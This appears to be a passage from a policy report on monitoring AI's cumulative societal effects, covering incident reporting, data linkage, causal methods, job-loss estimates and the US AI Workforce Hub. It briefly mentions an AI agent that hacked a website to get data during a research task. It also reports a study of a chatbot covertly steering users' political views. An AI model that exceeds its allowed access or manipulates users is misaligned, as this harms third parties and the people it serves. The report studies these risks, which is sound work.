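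The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airlines, set up a reporting programme. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over receiving the reports. NASA removes names before sharing a report. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless it involved a crime or an accident. NASA alerts the people who can fix urgent problems and publishes a newsletter of lessons for pilots.

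An AI version of aviation's confidential reporting system could let engineers report near misses without their employer's permission. An OpenAI engineer who found the Medicare breach in August could have told a neutral body, which would have known whom to contact in the Australian government. That body could also have warned other developers that an agent with a harmless research task might hack a website to get data. For this to work, the law would have to protect the engineer and, to some extent, the company. That protection would be controversial if the company had been careless. Aviation deals with this problem by keeping mandatory accident investigations separate from confidential reports of near misses.

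Even a trusted channel does not guarantee action. The Dallas Morning News found that American pilots had used NASA's system in late 2018 to report problems with the Boeing 737 MAX, and that one had called its flight manual "criminally insufficient". The reports did not concern the exact fault behind that October's Lion Air crash, and regulators did not ground the aircraft until March 2019, after a second crash, in Ethiopia.

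## Measuring effects on society that build up over time

An incident report describes something that happened to particular people at a particular time. Some of AI's effects can't be reported this way because they build up from many uses, each of which may be harmless alone. These effects are called cumulative impacts. Suppose a company hires nine graduates instead of ten because its staff get more done with AI. Nobody loses a job, and the graduate who would have been hired never finds out. If thousands of companies do the same, young people will find it much harder to start a career.

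Opinions can shift in the same way. If a chatbot's slant changes the vote of one user in a hundred, hardly any of those users will know, let alone complain. In an electorate of 100 million people who all used the chatbot, it would change a million votes.

People may also lose skills. A doctor who always reads scans with AI may slowly get worse at reading them alone. While the AI works, the hospital's results may even improve, so its managers have no reason to investigate. They would discover the loss during an outage, or if they regularly tested doctors without AI.

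Dependence on a few models can do harm even if no single user's results get worse. Suppose ten employers use ten unrelated screening programs, each of which wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants at random. The chance that all ten reject the same qualified applicant is 0.2<sup>10</sup>, or about one in 10 million. If the employers all switch to one model that wrongly rejects the same 20% every time, it will shut those applicants out of all ten companies. Each employer's error rate is still 20%, so none would notice a change.

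### Linking use to its effects

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) proposes that governments collect and link three kinds of information to find effects on society that build up over time. Integration data show which products and industries use a model. Application data show what people do with those products. Impact data, which range from incident reports to employment figures, show the results of that use.

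In the screening example, hosts could report that recruitment software accounts for a growing share of a model's traffic. The software's makers could report how many applications the model scores and rejects. Labour statistics could show whether some groups now take longer to find work. Each of these trends alone could have an innocent explanation. But if people over 50 started taking longer to find work in certain industries soon after those industries adopted the software, a regulator would have good reason to test the software for age discrimination.

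Stein and colleagues also want governments to link what they learn to a specific remedy. They cite the US Food and Drug Administration as an example, which combines population data with doctors' observations of individual patients. The agency can then add a warning to a drug's label or, in an extreme case, take the drug off the market.

The table lists some of the data they suggest collecting, with the uses and drawbacks they name. The last column shows who holds the nearest equivalent in 2026.

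| Data | Use | Drawback | Who collects it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of users and total volume | Shows how common AI is and how fast it is growing | Coarse, and a survey may do as well | AI companies, which publish some totals |
| Use by industry | Reveals over-reliance and market concentration in critical sectors | Could show competitors where the gaps in the market are | Hosts can measure traffic; the US Census Bureau asks firms whether they use AI |
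| Use by location | Lets analysts compare regional AI use with economic results | The same commercial risk | AI companies; OpenAI publishes figures for some American states |
| Time a host is unavailable | Helps limit the harm from outages | Competition already pushes hosts to avoid them | Hosts |
| Purpose, such as therapy or screening CVs | Tells regulators which uses to examine first | The same commercial risk | OpenAI and Anthropic, which estimate it from conversations |
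| Anonymised conversations, with consent | Helps researchers study over-reliance and failed safeguards | Threatens privacy, and people who agree to share may not be typical | Researchers, in collections such as WildChat |
| Refused requests and closed accounts | Measures misuse and how well safeguards work | Companies may look less hard for misuse, and attackers may learn from the figures | AI companies, which choose what to publish |
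| Incidents | Helps prevent repeated failures | Costs money, and "incident" is hard to define | Public databases, and authorities in places that require reports |

Companies hold most of this information, and governments have much less. *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (Beech, 2026) examines what American agencies collect. Every two weeks, the Census Bureau asks firms whether they have adopted AI and whether they plan to in the next year. Firms answer yes or no, so one that uses a chatbot to write an occasional email counts the same as one that has automated a department.

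The Census Bureau also has a programme that uses Social Security numbers to link workers to their employers over time. Linking these records to the bureau's AI surveys could show what happened to the staff of firms that adopted AI, but according to Beech the bureau has not done this. The employment records also lack occupations, so researchers could not use them to distinguish a firm's programmers from its receptionists.

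Governments could get more information from AI companies by asking for it or by passing a law that requires it. Stein and colleagues note that voluntary requests are more flexible, but the companies with the best relations with government may provide the most information, which would bias the results. A 2017 British law lets the Office for National Statistics require businesses to answer its surveys. Stein and Dunlop (2024) point out in *Safe beyond sale* that the office also continuously receives anonymised payment data from credit card providers and publishes the results for economic research. Payment records are about as commercially sensitive as AI usage figures, so this precedent weakens AI companies' objection to sharing those figures.

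The privacy objection applies mainly to conversations, and most of the data in the table are totals. But those totals would leave out people who run models on their own machines. If these people differ from users of hosted models, comparisons between regions or industries could be wrong as well as incomplete.

### Ways to show cause

Linked data can show that AI use and unemployment rose together, but not that one caused the other. To establish causation, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without AI.

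The most reliable method is a randomised trial. Researchers choose at random who gets an AI tool and later compare the two groups. Because the choice is random, any large difference between the groups probably comes from the tool. To run a trial, researchers must control who has access, recruit enough people and keep them in the trial long enough to see an effect, which could take years if they are studying how using AI changes doctors' skills.

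Researchers can also compare early and late adopters using difference-in-differences, the method economists used to study Italy's ChatGPT block. Suppose firms that adopted AI in 2024 cut their hiring from 100 people a month to 80, while similar firms that had not yet adopted it cut theirs from 100 to 92. The estimated effect of AI is 12 fewer hires a month, because the other eight would probably have been lost anyway. The method requires adoption dates, records from before those dates, and good reason to think the two groups would have changed alike without AI. That last condition often fails. A firm that already planned to shrink may buy AI to cope with having fewer staff, and researchers would then wrongly attribute the planned cuts to AI. Researchers can check whether hiring trends in the two groups already differed before either adopted AI.

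In a panel survey, researchers ask the same people the same questions for years. Surveys that question different people each time might find that the share of workers who feel confident writing without AI fell from 70% to 60%. A panel can also show whether confidence fell among people who had started using AI, and whether it fell after they started. Researchers have to start the panel early, keep people from dropping out and measure their AI use accurately. Beech notes that workers may not know about all the AI tools their employer uses. People who take up AI may also differ from those who do not, so a panel usually gives weaker evidence of cause than a trial.

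### Eight weeks with a persuasive chatbot

Most research on political persuasion by AI uses survey experiments, in which people agree to discuss a subject with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) ran two such experiments with 19,145 people in total and found leading models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But these experiments guarantee that a persuasive conversation takes place, whereas a company that secretly wanted to influence its users would have to wait for them to bring up a suitable subject.

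In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in more ordinary use. They built a chatbot with features such as web search and voice, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks, once people were used to the chatbot, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. They paid everyone to have at least ten conversations a week for eight more weeks.

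One group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's existing view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever it could raise the subject naturally. The other two groups used the same chatbot without these instructions, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary). The one open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. On support for a $1,500 monthly payment, these shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

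The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade anyone. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, just a third of the group had encountered the subject, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even then, 40% of the group never encountered it. Those who did usually got a brief aside, a median of 54 words about the policy per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The researchers estimated that the effect on people who received a covert argument was still only 0.068 standard deviations.

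The covert group also rated the chatbot as more biased and was less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company that argued more forcefully or more often would probably persuade more people, but more of them would notice.

The result is somewhat reassuring about this kind of manipulation. The researchers chose a policy on which few Americans have firm views, and the payments and suggested topics probably gave the chatbot more openings to persuade people than ordinary use would. But they changed only the chatbot's instructions, while a company could train a model to be more persuasive. Their weekly surveys found no clear sign that the effect was growing, but eight weeks is short compared with the years people may spend with one chatbot. Velez and colleagues also accept that an effect this small could matter in a close election.

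The study shows why it is useful to link survey experiments, which measure how much a persuasive conversation changes people's minds, with usage data on how often such conversations happen. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting. Anyone who relied on the experiments alone would greatly overestimate the danger.

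They also suggest detecting covert persuasion by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers become more political. This is easier than measuring the effect on voters, because an auditor could do it with a few thousand questions, while a study of voters needs far more people.

### How many people a study needs

Suppose a government wants to know whether a chatbot has raised support for a policy from 50% to 51%. It compares a group that uses the chatbot with one that does not. The two groups' results will almost always differ somewhat by chance, so the groups must be large enough to tell a one-point difference from random variation.

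Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance, or "power", of detecting a real effect. The standard formula for the number of people in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

A result has to be 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level, and the 0.84 provides the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.50 and p₂ = 0.51:

n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2499) / 0.01² ≈ 39,000

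The study therefore needs about 39,000 people in each group, or 78,000 altogether. Detecting a change of two points would take about 9,800 people in each group, and five points about 1,600. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of people needed. If only half of the first group used the chatbot, the average effect on that group would fall to half a point, and each group would need about 157,000 people.

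By this standard, even the chatbot trial was small. On the $1,500 question, it estimated a one-point effect, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7 points. The true effect would have had to be about 3.8 points for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The study is good evidence against a large covert effect on that question, but it cannot distinguish a one-point effect from none.

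Researchers need fewer people if they measure more precisely. Velez and colleagues also combined three questions, each with a five-point scale, and with this finer measure they did find a barely significant shift. Asking people both before and after helps too, because researchers can then adjust for existing differences. If the earlier and later answers had a correlation of 0.8, each group would need about 14,000 people instead of 39,000. But if a government gave the chatbot to whole schools or towns instead of individuals, the study would need more people, because classmates and neighbours influence one another.

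### The missing white-collar jobs

Employment figures cover millions of people, so random variation is less of a problem than finding the cause. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the group RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the researchers projected the 2005 to 2019 growth trend forward, which gave about 33.4 million jobs, while the actual number was about 31.9 million.

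White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers concluded that the decline came mostly from companies not hiring people, rather than from layoffs. Incident reports would miss this kind of change because there is no incident to report.

The Burning Glass Institute's report names AI only as a possible cause. Higher interest rates may have discouraged hiring, and many companies had taken on too many people during the pandemic. But the report's subtitle, "How AI is narrowing the first rung of office careers", presents AI as the cause without these caveats.

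The size of the shortfall also depends heavily on the assumed trend. Lowering the assumed growth in white-collar jobs after 2019 by half a percentage point a year would reduce the expected number of jobs by about 1.1 million and eliminate most of the shortfall. Other analysts chose different industries and years. Levanon, in *Three Million Missing Jobs*, put the gap at roughly 3 million, and Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) put it at 2.3 million, based on hiring from 2010 to 2019. All three estimates suggest that something has changed in office work, but none isolates the effect of AI.

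Comparing industries helps researchers narrow down the cause. The November report found that in the year to June 2026, entry-level jobs' share of postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries where AI use was widespread. In the economy as a whole, the share had hardly changed. Interest rates affect every industry, though some more than others, so they explain this difference less easily than they explain the total. But job advertisements are an imperfect guide to hiring. Beech cites a 2024 analysis in which 18% to 22% of online listings were for jobs that companies never meant to fill.

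A Census Bureau paper, *You’re (not) Hired*, uses official employment records instead. It compares young workers in industries more and less exposed to AI, and finds that greater exposure went with lower employment and fewer hires in most sectors. The timing fits an immediate effect on hiring after ChatGPT's release. However, a stricter comparison gives some evidence that the trends began to change earlier, around the start of the pandemic. If so, some of the decline would have happened without ChatGPT.

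A job's "exposure" to AI is also an estimate. Researchers typically divide each occupation into tasks and judge which ones AI could do, sometimes by asking a chatbot. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers* warns that the resulting scores depend on how researchers divide up the jobs and on whether a chatbot can judge its own abilities. A high score shows only that firms could use AI for a job. The Census Bureau could replace these estimates with data on firms' actual AI use if it linked its surveys to its employment records.

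The evidence makes it plausible that AI has affected young people's hiring, and perhaps likely in the most exposed industries, but it does not support blaming AI for 1.5 million missing jobs.

### When everyone uses AI

All these methods need a comparison. Sceptics can reasonably object that once every firm and voter uses AI, researchers will have no non-users to compare them with and will be unable to attribute any changes to AI.

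But people will still use AI in different amounts and for different purposes. Companies will release new versions, change prices and have outages at known times, and researchers can study what happens next. Researchers can also randomise how an AI behaves instead of who has it, as in the chatbot trial. A hospital could randomly pick half its doctors to read scans without AI one day a week, then test all the doctors after a year. That would show whether regular practice without AI preserves their skills, even if every hospital in the country used AI.

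Such studies measure the effect of more AI, less AI or a different AI. They cannot show what the economy would look like if nobody had invented AI. Comparing users with non-users can also mislead about the economy as a whole. Suppose firms with AI take customers from firms without it, so that the first group adds 5,000 jobs and the second loses 5,000. The comparison would put AI users 10,000 jobs ahead, although total employment had not changed. The sceptics are therefore right about some of the largest effects, and economists will have to estimate those with models of the whole economy, which rest on disputed assumptions.

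Records from before AI became widespread make these effects easier to measure. If a hospital tests how well its doctors read scans without AI before it installs a new system, it can retest them later and measure any skill they have lost. If it first tests them five years after installation, it can measure only their current skill. The best time to collect these baselines was before ChatGPT's release in 2022. AI agents are newer, so a baseline from 2026 would still be useful for measuring many of their effects.

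A baseline also has to be good enough to compare later data against. According to Beech, the US government's database of what each occupation involves has an average of only 71 observations per occupation, and some of its data date from 2006. The Census Bureau's yearly business survey asks more detailed questions about AI than its fortnightly one, but the questions have changed between editions, so analysts cannot easily follow one firm's adoption over time. Agencies could avoid this by keeping a few questions unchanged when they add new ones.

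### The American AI Workforce Hub

The United States is setting up an official programme to track AI's effects on work. President Trump's AI Action Plan told the Department of Labor to create it, and the department's *AI Workforce Hub* says it will combine public and private data on the demand for jobs and skills, AI adoption and productivity. In April 2026 an official said the hub would open in "the coming months", according to FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub*. The timetable was the same in June.

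The private data are the most promising part. In August Keith Sonderling, a senior official at the department, said that "the government does not have the data" and that large companies do. Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026) reports that the department signed memorandums of understanding with many technology companies. Sonderling named OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon among those sharing information on how businesses use AI and how they expect adoption to develop. Another official said in CDO Magazine's *Labor Department to Launch AI Workforce Hub With New Economic Data Insights* (2026) that many of the companies had never shared data with the government in this way.

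This could become the kind of data linking Stein and colleagues proposed in 2024. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts* suggests that the hub obtain anonymised usage statistics from AI developers and link them to other data. If OpenAI and its rivals reported use by industry and region every quarter, the department could check whether hiring fell first where use grew fastest.

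But companies that sell AI have a stake in what the hub finds, and if they share data voluntarily, they may be able to stop when the findings become embarrassing. A legal duty to supply the data would prevent that.

Congress has also pressed for better statistics. A directive attached to the 2026 budget told the Bureau of Labor Statistics to track AI's effects on the economy, including jobs lost and created. Nine senators from both parties followed up on it in the spring, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026). In June three senators introduced a bill to improve federal measurement of AI's effects on workers, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4742* (2026). Another bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act*, covers researchers' access to individual federal records under privacy rules, as well as forecasts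 of AI's effects on jobs.

The hub studies work, so it would not detect a change in voters' opinions, and it would detect a loss of medical skill only if the loss affected jobs or productivity.

### Thresholds and who would act on them

Suppose the hub reports that hiring of young office workers has fallen by 6%. Ministers who want to act will call this alarming, and those who do not will blame interest rates. Both could support their view by picking from the estimates of 1.5, 2.3 and 3 million missing jobs. This would be harder if they had agreed on the measure and the threshold before seeing the result.

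*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that in established risk management, an organisation decides how much risk it will accept before it analyses the risks it faces. The paper adds that AI changes so quickly that scientists often lack a stable consensus about its risks, which makes it hard to justify any particular number for acceptable risk.

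A government might compare the hiring of workers under 25 in the occupations most and least exposed to AI. If the gap widened by 5% and stayed that wide for a year, the Labor Department would have to publish an investigation within three months. If it widened by 15%, the government would have to submit a plan to the legislature. The lower threshold can allow some false alarms because an unnecessary investigation does little harm. The higher one should also require evidence that AI is the cause, since a large jobs programme or a new tax is hard to reverse.

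Governments should also keep the number of such measures small. If they watched 20 unrelated measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm per year, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 64%. A short list may miss an effect that nobody expected, so analysts should still be free to explore the data. But they should have to confirm anything they find with new data before governments act on it.

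An institution must also have the responsibility and power to act when a threshold is crossed. The Food and Drug Administration can act on what it learns about a drug because it has power over the product. A labour ministry usually has no power over AI companies. Withdrawing one model would also achieve little, since many models from several companies may contribute to a fall in hiring. The remedy may not involve models at all. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, a former White House economic adviser, wants the government to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services, which would require a decision by Congress.

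Other findings would go to other bodies. A medical regulator could require doctors to practise without AI. An election authority could demand an explanation if audits showed that a chatbot had begun to favour one party. If a few models screened most job applicants, an employment regulator could test those models for shared errors and require employers to offer human review. Each body would need access to the evidence and legal power to act on it. Legislators can provide both before any threshold is crossed.
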